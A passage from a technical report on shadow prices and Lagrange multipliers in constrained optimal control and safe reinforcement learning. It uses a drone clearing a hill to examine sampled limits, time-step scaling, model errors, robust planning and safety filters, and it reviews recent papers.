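One remedy is to add a margin of 0.0225 to the sampled limit, which keeps every flight with a step of 0.3 out of the ground. The cost rises to 1.0125, as expected from the price of 1. This is 0.0125 more than the cost of the best safe flight, because the margin must allow for the worst case. Bourdin and Dhar's valley needs no margin because straight lines between points on the valley floor pass above the floor.

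No bound of this kind holds if the ground can change abruptly. Suppose the ground is 0.1 higher only between t = 1.85 and t = 2.05. The samples at t = 1.8 and t = 2.1 miss this rise, so its price in the sampled problem is zero, although its true cost is 0.1.

Yang (2017), in *The connection between discrete and continuous state constraints optimal control systems*, proves for one-dimensional systems that the optimal cost and solution converge to those of the continuously constrained problem as sampled checks become more frequent. The proof assumes that the system can move to either side from any point on the constraint boundary. The drone can't do this because it never descends, but its cost still converges. Some sample always lies within half a step of the summit, so the highest sampled ground is at most Δ²/4 below the summit.

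### Multipliers from a solver

A *direct method* replaces the control problem with an optimisation problem in finitely many unknowns, and a standard solver returns one multiplier for each constraint. *Covector mapping* converts these multipliers into the costate and the constraint measure.

We can derive the simplest version by hand. Write the dynamics as x_{k+1} = x_k + f_kΔ, with multiplier P_k, and the limit as h(x_k, t_k) ≤ 0, with multiplier M_k. The Lagrangian is

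Σr_kΔ + ΣP_k·(x_k + f_kΔ − x_{k+1}) − ΣM_k·h(x_k, t_k)

Setting its derivative in x_k to zero gives

P_k − P_{k−1} = −H_xΔ + M_k·h_x

In continuous time, the costate equation is dp = −H_x dt + h_x dμ. So P_k approximates the costate directly, and M_k is the weight of μ on the interval around t_k. If μ has a density there, M_k is roughly that density times Δ, so M_k/Δ approximates the density.

The multiplier on the dynamics may also need dividing by Δ to give the costate, depending on how the programmer wrote the constraint. If it is instead written as (x_{k+1} − x_k)/Δ = f_k, the equation has been divided by Δ, so its multiplier is Δ times as large. For the drone before the summit, the solver would return 0.3 at a step of 0.3 and 0.03 at a step of 0.03, although the costate is 1 in both cases. Reading the raw output as a price would wrongly suggest that height loses its value as the sampling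 gets finer.

Many solvers write the dynamics this way and use unequal steps. They approximate the integral of the reward by a weighted sum over chosen points, and these *quadrature weights* replace Δ. *Method for Solving Bang-Bang and Singular Optimal Control Problems* (2021) divides the solver's multiplier at each point by that point's weight to get the costate. These methods place their points closer together near the ends of an interval, so the weights are smaller there, and the raw multipliers shrink towards the ends even when the costate is constant. When the dynamics are in integral form, each multiplier affects several points, and the conversion also needs the integration matrix. *Integral Form of Legendre-Gauss-Lobatto Collocation for Optimal Control* (2025) derives this conversion for a method that has one fewer multiplier than points but still yields a costate at every point.

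A solver can also search over only the control's parameters and compute the path by simulation, so there are no multipliers on the dynamics to convert into costates. *The Direct Shooting Method is a Complete Method* (2021) recovers the costate from the path and the control, and shows that this costate converges to the optimal one as the parameterised control approaches the optimal control.

*Costate Estimation and Covector Mapping for Bernstein Polynomial Direct Methods* (Cichella, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid violations between samples. The method represents the path as a polynomial whose shape depends on a set of *control points*, and imposes the limits on those points rather than on the path at sample times. The polynomial never leaves the range of its control points, so a fixed ceiling that holds at the control points holds at every moment. The conversion uses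 the same quadrature weight for every point, 1/(N + 1) for a polynomial of degree N on the interval from 0 to 1. It doesn't need the extra conditions that earlier methods often required to make the costate correct at the ends.

This safety comes with lower accuracy, because the error for a smooth function shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. Cichella and colleagues prove uniform convergence under assumptions about how the control points converge. Continuous approximations can't converge uniformly to a costate that jumps, so for problems like the drone's, at best only the weights converge.

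### Counting steps instead of seconds

A reinforcement learning program usually discounts future rewards by a fixed factor γ per step. As a rule of thumb, this gives it a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, beyond which rewards hardly count. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, which is 2 seconds if each step lasts 0.02 seconds but only 0.2 seconds if each step lasts 0.002 seconds.

This matters for safety because the danger often comes later than the action that causes it. A car that closes on a lorry at 5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs one second to match its speed. With the same γ, a violation one second ahead has a weight of 0.61 if steps last 0.02 seconds, but only 0.007 if they last 0.002 seconds. With the shorter steps, the multiplier has to be about 90 times larger to have the same effect on the decision to brake now. It would then mostly compensate for the heavier discounting, and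 would no longer be the price of the original limit.

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives the standard correction. If γ is the discount per second and r the reward per second, a step of length Δ should use the discount factor γ^Δ and the reward rΔ. Shortening the step from 0.02 to 0.002 seconds therefore raises the discount factor per step from 0.99 to about 0.999, which keeps the horizon at 2 seconds.

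The same reasoning applies to the safety budget d and the multiplier λ. Suppose a new step length multiplies every return by a and every total cost by b. The best return for a given budget changes from F(d) to aF(d/b). To describe the same task, the budget must become bd, and the price becomes (a/b)F′(d). The step size η of dual ascent needs a factor of a/b², since it converts a cost into a change in λ. For a step one tenth as long, with the discount corrected, this gives:

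| How the program adds up | Budget d | Multiplier λ | Dual step size η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost both multiplied by the step | Same | Same | Same |
| Reward multiplied by the step, cost counts unsafe steps | × 10 | ÷ 10 | ÷ 100 |
| Reward and cost both added up per step | × 10 | Same | ÷ 10 |

For example, a budget of 25 unsafe steps allows 0.5 seconds in unsafe states if each step lasts 0.02 seconds, but only 0.05 seconds if each step lasts 0.002 seconds. An engineer who shortens the step this way and keeps the same budget unintentionally makes the limit ten times stricter.

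Lengthening the step is more dangerous. Suppose the drone's program penalises each unsafe sample, the reward is −∫u dt, and climbing lowers the reward by 0.99. With a step of 0.03, a drone that never climbs is unsafe at 66 samples, so any penalty weight above about 0.015 makes it fly safely. With a step of 0.3, it is unsafe at only 6 samples, so the weight must exceed 0.165. A weight of 0.02 therefore keeps the drone safe at the shorter step. At the longer step, the total penalty for never climbing is only 0.12, so the drone flies into the hill.

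A tolerance on discounted cost also corresponds to a number of steps, so the time it represents depends on the step length. The unsafe step that ALaM tolerates 230 steps ahead is 4.6 seconds away with steps of 0.02 seconds, but 0.46 seconds away with steps of 0.002 seconds.

### Learning at short and irregular steps

Even with correct scaling, the Q-function loses its dependence on the action as the time step shrinks. Tallec and colleagues proved that the differences between actions' Q-values shrink in proportion to the step, formalising a 1994 argument by Leemon Baird. If one action is worth 1 more per second than another, its Q-value is higher by 0.02 at a step of 0.02 seconds but by only 0.002 at a step of 0.002 seconds. A critic with an error of 0.01 can rank the two actions at the longer step but not at the shorter one. In Tallec and colleagues' experiments, standard Q-learning methods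 got worse as the step shrank.

To fix this, they learned the advantage divided by the time step, an earlier form of Hernandez and colleagues' advantage rate, and used exploration noise that persists over time. The cost critic in safe reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the policy compares actions by A_r − λA_c and both advantages shrink with the time step. Dividing both by the time step leaves λ, the shadow price, unchanged.

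Other ways of helping the agent learn do disturb the prices. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023, *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*) trained PPO on a simulated reaching task with actions every 4 to 64 milliseconds. Settings that worked at the default of about 16 milliseconds gave a return near zero at 4. A batch with a fixed number of steps covers less time when the steps are shorter, so they made the batch size inversely proportional to the step length, which helped.

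Correcting the discount helped only for steps longer than the default. For shorter steps it made the results worse, possibly because the policy gradient then sums over more samples and becomes noisier. The rule therefore corrects γ only for longer steps. With γ = 0.99 at 16 milliseconds, the horizon is 1.6 seconds. At 4 milliseconds the rule keeps γ at 0.99, so the horizon falls to 0.4 seconds. The measured undiscounted return improved, but a multiplier learned with this rule would belong to a different discounted problem at each short step length, so one couldn't compare its values across step lengths as prices.

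De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a smaller mismatch that remains even with the right γ. The usual return gives the first reward full weight, although the program receives it only at the end of the first step. Each reward is therefore taken at the end of its interval but discounted as if it came at the start. They correct this by multiplying each reward by one more factor of γ^Δ.

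With a fixed step, the correction scales all returns equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If we apply it to both reward and cost, λ also stays the same, but a budget on discounted cost must shrink by the same factor, a 1% reduction at γ^Δ = 0.99.

When the steps are irregular, the correction affects what the program learns. De Asis and Sutton tested it on a simulated servo motor with intervals that varied around 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds and a 1% chance of a gap of about one second. After tuning, the corrected return never did worse than the usual one, and its advantage grew with the average interval. The discount was 0.25 per second, so the correction gives anything that arrives after a one-second gap a quarter of its original weight. That weighting is right for the discounted integral, but a designer may not want it for a safety cost, since a second without control is dangerous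 in itself.

Checking a sampled limit more often makes it safer and acting more often makes learning harder, but checks and actions don't need the same time step. Farrahi and Mahmood ran their simulator every 2 milliseconds, let the program act at multiples of that step, and summed the rewards between actions. A safety program can add up violations in the same way. If the drone chooses a climb rate every 0.3 units of time but the program checks its height every 0.03, the best flight has a cost of 0.9999, no violation exceeds 0.000225, and the multiplier is again 1, at t = 2.01.

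## Prices computed from a wrong model

Every price so far has been computed from the correct dynamics. Engineers often plan with an approximate model or train in a simulator, and the real system behaves differently. This mismatch affects the costate by changing both the path and f_x, the derivative of the dynamics with respect to the state, which the costate equation uses to carry prices backward in time, and f_x can be wrong even when the path is right.

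### Accurate predictions with inaccurate derivatives

Suppose a robot stays wherever it is parked, so its true dynamics are x_{k+1} = x_k, but a learned model has x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.001·sin(10x_k). The model's prediction is exact for a robot parked at x = 0, and its one-step error is at most 0.001 anywhere. But the model's slope at x = 0 is 1.01, and the backward recursion multiplies the price by this slope at every step. Over 100 steps, the computed price grows by a factor of 2.7, while the true price doesn't change.

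In *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fit a network to predict the next state by minimizing squared error, then compute costates by running the costate recursion through the network's Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives). The method beat several standard algorithms on simulated control tasks, but the squared error doesn't measure the Jacobian's accuracy, and a high return doesn't show that the costates are right. If the task has no final reward, the method also sets the costate to zero at the end of each simulated run, so a hazard just beyond that point has no effect on the price.

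A small prediction error limits the Jacobian error only if the curvature of the prediction error is also bounded. The same is true for the slope of a critic. *Open-DiffLoco* (2026), which trains four-legged robots to walk, notes that squared-error training doesn't guarantee such a bound.

We can also see how Jacobian errors add up. Let A_k be the true Jacobian, Â_k the model's, and e_k the error in the costate. If the reward's derivatives are correct,

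e_k = Â_k·e_{k+1} + (Â_k − A_k)·p_{k+1}

Each Jacobian error is multiplied by the true price one step later, and the model's dynamics then carry the result back to earlier steps. Errors therefore distort the computed prices most where the true price is high, such as just before a safety limit with a large penalty. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to track motions, derives a similar sum that runs forwards in time. That sum implies that the model mainly needs to be accurate on the states the policy visits.

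One partial remedy is to use the model only for derivatives. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025) takes the path from an accurate simulator and evaluates the learned model's derivatives along it. *Policy Optimization for Unknown Systems using Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (2025) does much the same for an unknown system with an inexact model. This corrects the path but leaves the errors in the model's Jacobian. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva, 2026) instead uses samples of the true Jacobian to initialise the model. With little data, this worked better than initial training on predictions alone. However, it requires derivatives of the true dynamics, which a differentiable simulator can supply but a real robot can't.

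### A drone that climbs less than planned

Suppose the drone's true dynamics are dx/dt = bu, but the plan assumes b = 1. If b is 0.9, perhaps because of a worn propeller, the drone gains only 90% of the planned height. Both flights are then 0.1 too low at the summit. The flight that follows the hillside is underground from t = 1 until about t = 2.32, and the flight that climbs early is underground for half as long.

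With the reward −∫u dt, the true Hamiltonian is (bp − 1)u. On the hillside the best control lies between its bounds, so p = 1/b. The measure is still a single atom at the summit, but its weight is 1/b, or 1.11 instead of 1. This is the correct price because each unit of height takes 1.11 units of control.

The size of the height error doesn't determine the size of the price error. Suppose b = 1 but a steady downdraft lowers the drone at a rate of 0.05. The planned flight is again 0.1 too low at the summit, yet the planned price of 1 is correct, because the downdraft doesn't change how much control a unit of height takes.

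The right control does not imply the right price. For example, a drone that measures its height and adjusts u to stay on the ground operates optimally at b = 0.9, even if its software still contains a price of 1.

This feedback works only while the drone can climb as fast as the ground rises. At t = 1 the ground rises at rate 2 and the drone's maximum climb rate is 3b, so b must be at least 2/3. If b is smaller, a policy that waits for contact with the ground cannot keep the drone safe. At b = 0.5, the drone goes 0.06 underground even if it climbs at full power from the moment of contact.

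| True b | Correct price | Latest time to start climbing | Shortfall of the original plan at the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| 0.18 | 5.6 | 0 | 0.82 |

The drone can fly safely down to b ≈ 0.18 if it starts climbing in time. The price rises smoothly throughout, so it does not show where waiting for contact becomes unsafe.

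### An ignored lag

An error in b changes the size of the multipliers. Leaving out part of the dynamics can also change their form. Suppose the motors respond with a lag τ = 0.1, so that u is the commanded climb rate and v is the actual one:

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = (u − v)/τ

Integrating the second equation gives x = ∫u dt − τv, so the drone is always τv lower than a model without the lag predicts. The flight that follows the hillside goes as much as 0.15 underground, at about t = 1.24. The flight that climbs early has levelled off long before the summit, so it is almost unaffected.

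The lag also raises the constraint's order from one to two, because dh/dt = 2(2 − t) − v no longer contains u. The drone, like the car behind the lorry, can therefore no longer avoid the limit at the last moment.

The lag changes the multipliers for the reward −½∫u² dt, for which the measure had no atoms. While the drone follows the ground, the costate for height is 2(2 − t), with or without the lag. But the lag adds a second costate, for the climb rate, which can't jump because the limit involves only height. The conditions then hold only if the height costate drops by 2τ when the drone reaches the ground and again when it leaves.

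| | No lag | Lag of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the ground | 1.73 to 2 | 1.81 to 1.90 |
| Density while on the ground | 2 | 2 |
| Atoms | None | 0.2 at each end |
| Total weight | 0.536 | 0.575 |

The total price rises by only 7%, but the two atoms now make up 70% of it. A multiplier network with a maximum output of 2 per unit of time could represent the price computed without the lag, but not the price computed with it. The lag-free model also puts a weight of 0.2 on the last 0.1 units of time before the summit. The real drone has left the ground by then, so the correct price there is zero.

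Even so, ignoring a lag in the derivatives can help training. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) trains a drone to fly through gaps. It simulates the path with a full model but computes gradients through a simpler one that omits the thrust lag and assumes the drone reaches its commanded rotation rate instantly. The full model's gradients are stiff and slow to compute, and the simpler ones improved training without hurting performance. Training can tolerate errors in a policy gradient as long as it points in a useful direction, but a price has to be the right size.

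### When a wrong model gives the right control

In *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, Malikopoulos (2026) studies when a control computed from a wrong model is still optimal for the real system, which control engineers call the *plant*. The model and the plant receive the same control, and the model's cost includes a penalty equal to β(t) times the squared difference between their states. The penalty affects the model's costate but doesn't contain the control u, so it has no direct effect on the choice of control. In *Safety-Constrained Optimal Control and Hamiltonian-Gradient Learning for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Kounatidis and Malikopoulos (2026) extend the theory to safety constraints and test it on robots.

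Both papers minimise cost, so the best control minimises the Hamiltonian. At a given moment, the same control is best for the model and the plant if:

- both Hamiltonians are strictly convex in u,
- both have the same slope in u at that control, and
- the control minimises one of them over the allowed set.

For the controls to agree over the whole task, the theorem also requires the model and plant to have the same state at almost every moment. The slopes are equal if f_u, the costate and the constraint multiplier are the same for the model and the plant.

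The Hamiltonian can have the same slope in u for the model and the plant even when their costates differ. In the drone problem with reward −∫u dt, the slope before the summit is bp − 1. The model has b = 1 and p = 1, while the plant has b = 0.9 and p ≈ 1.11, so the errors in the price and the dynamics cancel and both slopes are zero. But the Hamiltonian is linear in u, so a zero slope doesn't determine the control, and the planned flight still hits the hill. With the reward −½∫u² dt, the control is unique, but the slopes differ. The model's climb command is 0.536, whereas the plant needs 0.595.

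The theorem requires the model and the plant to have the same state at all times under the same control, so the model must predict the plant exactly along the optimal path. The theorem allows errors only away from that path or in derivatives.

The numerical example in the earlier paper doesn't meet this requirement. The plant, dx/dt = 0.3x + 1.3u, is unstable, and the model, dx/dt = −0.6x + 0.7u, is stable. The cost includes a term that switches between 200u and −200u. On its own, this term would push u to ±1,000, but u must stay between −0.05 and 0.05. In both problems, the term determines the control's sign and the limits determine its size. Malikopoulos acknowledges that the slopes differ and that the limits make the controls agree. The prices still differ greatly. Leaving out the mismatch penalty, we calculate that an extra unit of x at the start raises the plant's cost by about 190 and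 the model's by about 1.2.

Kounatidis and Malikopoulos ran an experiment with two small robot cars. The rear car starts 4 metres behind the front car at 0.5 m/s, aims for 0.6 m/s and must stay at least 1 metre behind. The front car drives at 0.1 m/s. The rear car's speed follows dv/dt = (ku − v)/τ, with k = 1.4 and τ = 0.1 for the plant, but k = 1.2 and τ = 0.3 for the model. The sufficient condition fails because f_u = k/τ is 14 for the plant and 4 for the model. The researchers drove the car once with the control law based on the model and once with the law based on the plant's parameters, and reported that the model-based law recovered the optimal control.

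Most of this agreement comes from the input limits, which are 0.1 and 0.4:

| Phase | Steady input, plant's parameters | Steady input, model's parameters | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising at 0.6 m/s | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.4 for both |
| Following at 0.1 m/s | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.1 for both |

Without the limits, the inputs computed from the model would make the robot cruise at 0.7 m/s instead of 0.6 and follow at 0.117 m/s instead of 0.1. With the limits, the two control laws still differ for about the first half-second, when the law based on the plant starts at 0.37 and the law based on the model is already clipped to 0.4.

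The input limits also cause a safety problem. At the lowest input of 0.1, the plant's steady speed is 0.14 m/s, faster than the car in front. If the controller switches to following when the gap reaches 1 metre, the stated dynamics imply that the robot reaches that gap after about 6.6 seconds, keeps closing, and is about 0.4 metres too close by the end of the 15 seconds. Like the drone with b below 2/3, it has no control that keeps it at the safety limit. The best safe control would slow down earlier, so under this switching rule neither law is optimal for the constrained problem.

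The second part of the paper learns the slope of the plant's Hamiltonian online from data, for scalar systems of the form dx/dt = ax + bu + d with quadratic costs and no active constraints. The program adds small exploratory changes to the control, records the cost over 0.1-second windows, and uses least squares to estimate b times the costate, which is all it needs to improve the policy. On a robot that alternated between target speeds of 0.6 and 0 m/s, the learned policies converged to the exact solutions. The team passed the robot's commands through a software filter to make it follow the assumed dynamics, so this was an easier test than controlling an unknown mechanical system.

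For the drone with reward −∫u dt, the product bp equals 1 before the summit for every b, so learning the product gives no information about the price p = 1/b. In the quadratic problem, the same least-squares fit also estimates the value function's coefficients, which determine the costate. An engineer who needs the price should therefore compute it from those coefficients rather than from the product.

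### Pricing against the worst case

If the engineer knows only a range of possible dynamics, another option is to plan for the worst of them. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write the dynamics as a nominal model plus an error term with parameters ξ from a bounded set. The policy minimises the cost, while an adversary chooses ξ to maximise it. The costate follows the usual equation along the adversary's dynamics, and it also gives the adversary's gradient:

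dJ/dξ = ∫p·f_ξ dt

The costate therefore gives a shadow price for model errors as well as for displacements. For the drone at b = 1, the gradient of the best reward with respect to b is ∫p·u dt = 1. This predicts a loss of 0.1 if b drops to 0.9, and the actual loss is 0.111.

In each iteration of the main algorithm, the policy takes one gradient step, then the adversary takes several until its dynamics are close to the worst case for that policy. With exact gradients, the stated guarantee is that the worst-case cost approaches its best value geometrically. With sampled gradients, the number of runs needed to reach an error of ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε². The assumptions include smooth dynamics and costs, and gradients that stay large whenever the policy or the adversary is far from its optimum. They also limit how much the adversary can change the distribution of visited states between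 rounds.

The proof appears to have a gap. It bounds the factor by which a change in the dynamics can multiply a policy's cost, then applies the same factor to the difference between two policies' costs. But a policy that is optimal for the old dynamics has zero excess cost under them, so multiplying by any factor still gives zero, while its excess cost under the new dynamics is usually positive.

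The experiments used a linear system with a neural network as the error term. One test ran 100 steps of the adversary against each trained policy, and the other used 50 randomly chosen dynamics. The table gives normalised costs for the shortest time step. The costate method here uses a randomised policy, while the pathwise method tracks how the state responds to each policy parameter.

| Training | Under attack | Random dynamics, average | Random dynamics, highest |
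|---|---|---|---|
| Costate, ordinary | 0.510 | 0.099 | 0.358 |
| Costate, robust | 0.410 | 0.123 | 0.423 |
| Pathwise, ordinary | 0.550 | 0.094 | 0.353 |
| Pathwise, robust | 0.434 | 0.120 | 0.465 |

Robust training lowered the cost under attack by about a fifth but raised the average cost under random dynamics by about a quarter. It even raised the highest cost among the random dynamics. Each method had only five runs, and the standard errors under attack were between 0.11 and 0.16, so the benefit is less certain than the averages suggest.

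Veeravalli and colleagues don't include safety constraints, and an adversary that attacks only the cost may not improve safety. For example, a fixed list of climb commands has the same cost for the drone at every value of b. If the objective leaves out the hill, the costate is zero, and so is the adversary's gradient.

With the hill included and b anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the worst case for a fixed plan is b = 0.9. The robust plan commands a total climb of 1.11, and the worst-case price is also 1.11. If b turns out to be 1, the drone flies 0.11 higher than necessary. A drone that measures its height can stop at 1 instead.

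A worst-case price can also be infinite even when every individual price is finite. Suppose we add a ceiling at height 1.05. For each b in the range, some plan passes between the hill and the ceiling. But a fixed plan that clears the hill at b = 0.9 reaches 1.22 at b = 1.1 and hits the ceiling. So no fixed plan is safe for the whole range, however much reward the engineer gives up. Feedback on height solves the problem.

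### Tightening the limit

A simpler approach, called *constraint tightening*, keeps the wrong model and adds a margin m to the limit, as for a sampled limit, so that the planned flight stays at least m above the ground. For the drone with reward −∫u dt, each unit of margin again reduces the reward by 1.

The engineer can't determine the required margin m from the price. At b = 0.9 the original plan falls 0.1 short, but adding a margin of 0.1 raises the drone only to 0.99, because it also gains just 90% of the extra height. The margin must be 1/b − 1, which is 0.111 at b = 0.9 and 0.25 at b = 0.8. The model's price is 1 in both cases because it is computed with b = 1.

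The lag is an even clearer example. With τ = 0.1, a flight that follows the hillside needs a margin of about 0.17 and one that climbs early needs almost none, but the lag-free model gives both the same multiplier.

To choose m, the engineer needs a bound on how far the real path can stray from the planned one. For a crude bound, suppose b may be off by 0.1 and u can be as high as 3. The climb rate may then be off by 0.3, which accumulates to a height error of 0.6 by the summit. A margin of 0.6 is safe, but it adds more than five times as much cost as the 0.111 that the drone needs. The engineer can use the price to estimate how much cost a better bound would save.

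Frequent measurement also reduces the margin. If the drone follows the hillside at b = 0.9 but measures its height every 0.1 units of time and replans from that height, its largest shortfall drops from 0.1 to about 0.02 because the errors no longer accumulate over the whole climb.

For large margins, the price underestimates the lost reward, as Boyd and Vandenberghe's inequality implies. With the reward −½∫u² dt, multiplying the price of 0.536 by a margin of 0.111 gives a predicted loss of 0.060, while the actual loss in the model is 0.063. The error from using the wrong model is larger here. At b = 0.9 the true price is 0.536/b² = 0.66, so the model's price is about a fifth too low for any further tightening of the real limit.

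## Multipliers in safety filters around a trained policy

Feedback can keep a system safe even when its plan came from a wrong model. A *safety filter* adds such feedback to a trained policy. It checks each action just before the system carries it out and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that keeps the state safe. The filter finds this change by solving a small optimisation problem, which has its own multiplier.

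Suppose the dynamics are dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u and the policy proposes the action π(x). Write L_f h for the rate at which h would change with no control, and L_g h for the amount that each unit of control adds to that rate. If h also depends on time, as it does for the drone, L_f h includes that change. The filter solves

minimise |u − π(x)|² subject to L_f h + L_g h·u ≤ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The left side of the condition is dh/dt. In a safe state h is negative, so h may rise towards zero, but more slowly the closer it gets. If some allowed control meets the condition at every safe state, h is a *control barrier function*.

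Attach a multiplier κ ≥ 0 to the condition. Stationarity gives u = π(x) − ½κ·L_g h. If the proposed action already meets the condition, κ is zero. Otherwise the condition holds with equality, and substituting for u gives

κ = 2·max(0, L_f h + L_g h·π(x) + αh)/|L_g h|²

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same solution with the sign of h reversed and the factor of 2 absorbed into the correction. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers time-varying barriers and minimises half the squared change, which halves the multiplier.

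The formula assumes that the control has no bounds and that L_g h isn't zero. For the car behind the lorry, L_g h is zero because the constraint has order two. The engineer can instead limit the closing speed, which braking changes directly, to a constant times the distance left before the ten-metre line.

### A price for changing the action

Suppose the drone's policy always proposes u = 0. Then L_f h = 2(2 − t) and L_g h = −1, so κ = 2·max(0, 2(2 − t) + αh). With a large α, the filter does nothing until the drone is about to touch the ground at t = 1. It then makes the drone climb at rate 2(2 − t). The resulting flight is optimal for the reward −∫u dt. On the ground, h = 0, so κ = 4(2 − t).

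| Time | Filter multiplier κ | Indirect multiplier ν | Constraint measure μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 1 | 4 | 1 | No weight |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | No weight |
| 2 | 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 | Atom of weight 1 |

The path is the same, but the prices differ because the objectives are different. At t = 1.5 the filter changes the climb rate from 0 to 1. If h were allowed to rise at 0.1, a climb rate of 0.9 would be enough, and the squared change would fall by 0.19, close to the 0.2 that κ predicts. The total reward would stay the same, because the drone would have to make up the lost height before the summit. Lower ground would increase the total reward only at the summit, where the ground is level and the filter has nothing to correct.

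The constant α also affects when the drone climbs and how high it goes. At α = 10 it starts climbing at about t = 0.9 and levels off almost exactly at height 1. At α = 1 the filter is more conservative, so the drone climbs from the start and levels off at 1.46, which is 46% more climbing than safety requires.

The filter multiplier κ resembles the indirect multiplier ν, since both apply to dh/dt. They are equal if the filter optimises the right quantity. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the control with the best Hamiltonian that meets the barrier condition, instead of the one closest to a proposed control. It computes the Hamiltonian with the value gradient of the problem without the limit. For the drone that gradient is zero, so the filter maximises −u subject to u ≥ 2(2 − t). Its multiplier is 1 on the hillside,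 the same as ν.

Even this filter accounts for only the next moment. With the reward −½∫u² dt, both filters still act only when the drone reaches the ground at t = 1, and then keep it along the ground, which gives a reward of −0.667. The best flight starts climbing immediately and has a reward of −0.262. It meets the ground only at t = 1.73, and from then on ν is 2(2 − t), half of κ. Between t = 1 and t = 1.73, the filtered drone has a positive multiplier, while the best flight is still above the ground and its multiplier is zero.

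*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) starts from the standard filter and constructs total objectives for which control laws based on it are optimal. Any shadow price derived this way applies to the constructed objective rather than the engineer's. *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026) gives the multiplier its own dynamics and a desired steady value, so its size is partly a design choice.

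### Training the policy through the filter

A policy can learn to plan ahead if it trains with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such a policy can perform as well as one trained with the safety constraint, provided the filter is permissive enough to change only actions that would lead to a state from which no safe path exists.

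With the reward −½∫u² dt, the drone's policy would learn to propose a rate of 0.536 from the start, and κ would be zero until t = 1.73. After that, any proposal up to 2(2 − t) produces the same flight, because the filter raises lower proposals to that rate. κ then depends on which of these equivalent proposals the policy learns, and it could be zero throughout the flight even though the shadow price of the limit is 0.536. A zero κ means that the proposed action is acceptable, but the limit can still reduce the reward.

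*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) tested this kind of training with a learned filter. A critic estimates the worst future h after each action, and a second network outputs the corrected action. The task policy learns only from the reward of the filtered actions. In one test, a point mass had to stay within distance 1 of the origin, although the reward was highest at distance 2. From starts where safety was possible, FAITH was always safe and had an average return of −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the exact solution. When the policy didn't train through the filter, the return fell to −230.5 and the safety rate to 97.5%.

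On a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, the FAITH filter raised the share of safe walks from 80.4% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the return. A simpler filter, which used a barrier function for a reduced model of the robot, kept 99.7% of walks safe at its best setting, with almost the same return. When the robot was pushed at the start, FAITH was safe in 85.5% of episodes and the best simpler filter in 84.5%. FAITH's return was lower in this test because it sometimes let the robot fall away from the protected area.

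FAITH's correction network minimises the squared change in the action plus a weight times the predicted violation. Because the violation isn't squared, this is an exact penalty, and in simple cases the weight must be at least the largest κ. This fits the point-mass ablation, where a quarter of the standard weight gave a safety rate of 0.01%, half gave 99.99%, and double gave 100% with a slightly lower return. The weight only has to exceed a threshold, so it isn't a shadow price.

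### The gradient of a safety value

An action can look safe now and still make a crash unavoidable. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* accounts for this with a safety value function

W(x, t) = min over controls of the largest h from time t onwards

If W ≤ 0, some control keeps the system safe, and −W is the smallest margin along the safest path. The F that Yu and colleagues use measures the same thing for the current policy rather than the safest one. In this report's signs, W satisfies

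max{h − W, W_t + min over u of W_x·f} = 0

Either the system is closest to danger now, or W stays constant along the safest path.

For the drone at t = 0, the safest control is to climb at full rate. The closest approach is at t = 0.5, so W = −2.75 − x. An extra unit of height adds one unit of clearance, so W has slope −1. Apart from its sign, this slope is a costate whose objective is the smallest clearance rather than the reward. If the reward's penalty on climbing doubled, the reward's costate would double, but the slope of W would stay the same. A controller that followed only the slope of W would climb at rate 3 throughout and end at height 9.

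Along this safest path, the costate drops to zero at t = 0.5, because height gained later can't improve the closest approach. For the drone that starts at −2.75, this costate is the abnormal one, with ψ = 0.

W can also correct a poorly chosen barrier. At t = 0, a drone at −2.75 is 0.25 above the ground and must climb at rate 3 immediately. A filter that uses h as the barrier with α = 10 requires a climb rate of only 1.5, and the drone soon has no safe option. A filter that uses W requires full climb from the start.

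*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (2024) uses W to replace the state constraint with a constraint on the control, then optimises the total objective. For the drone on the hillside, the constraint becomes u ≥ 2(2 − t), and its multiplier in the total-reward problem is ν. *HJB Based Optimal Safe Control Using Control Barrier Functions* (2021) similarly puts a barrier condition inside the total-cost problem, but assumes that the value function is smooth.

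Other methods keep separate gradients for reward and safety. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), Li, Kim and Herbert train a policy to follow the reward critic's gradient in states that it can keep safe, and the safety critic's gradient elsewhere. Separate coefficients scale the two gradients, so their ratio is not a shadow price. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rao, Jayanth and colleagues combine the two objectives by capping the reward value at the safety value, so the result depends on how the engineer scales the safety margin relative to the reward.

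### Predictive controllers

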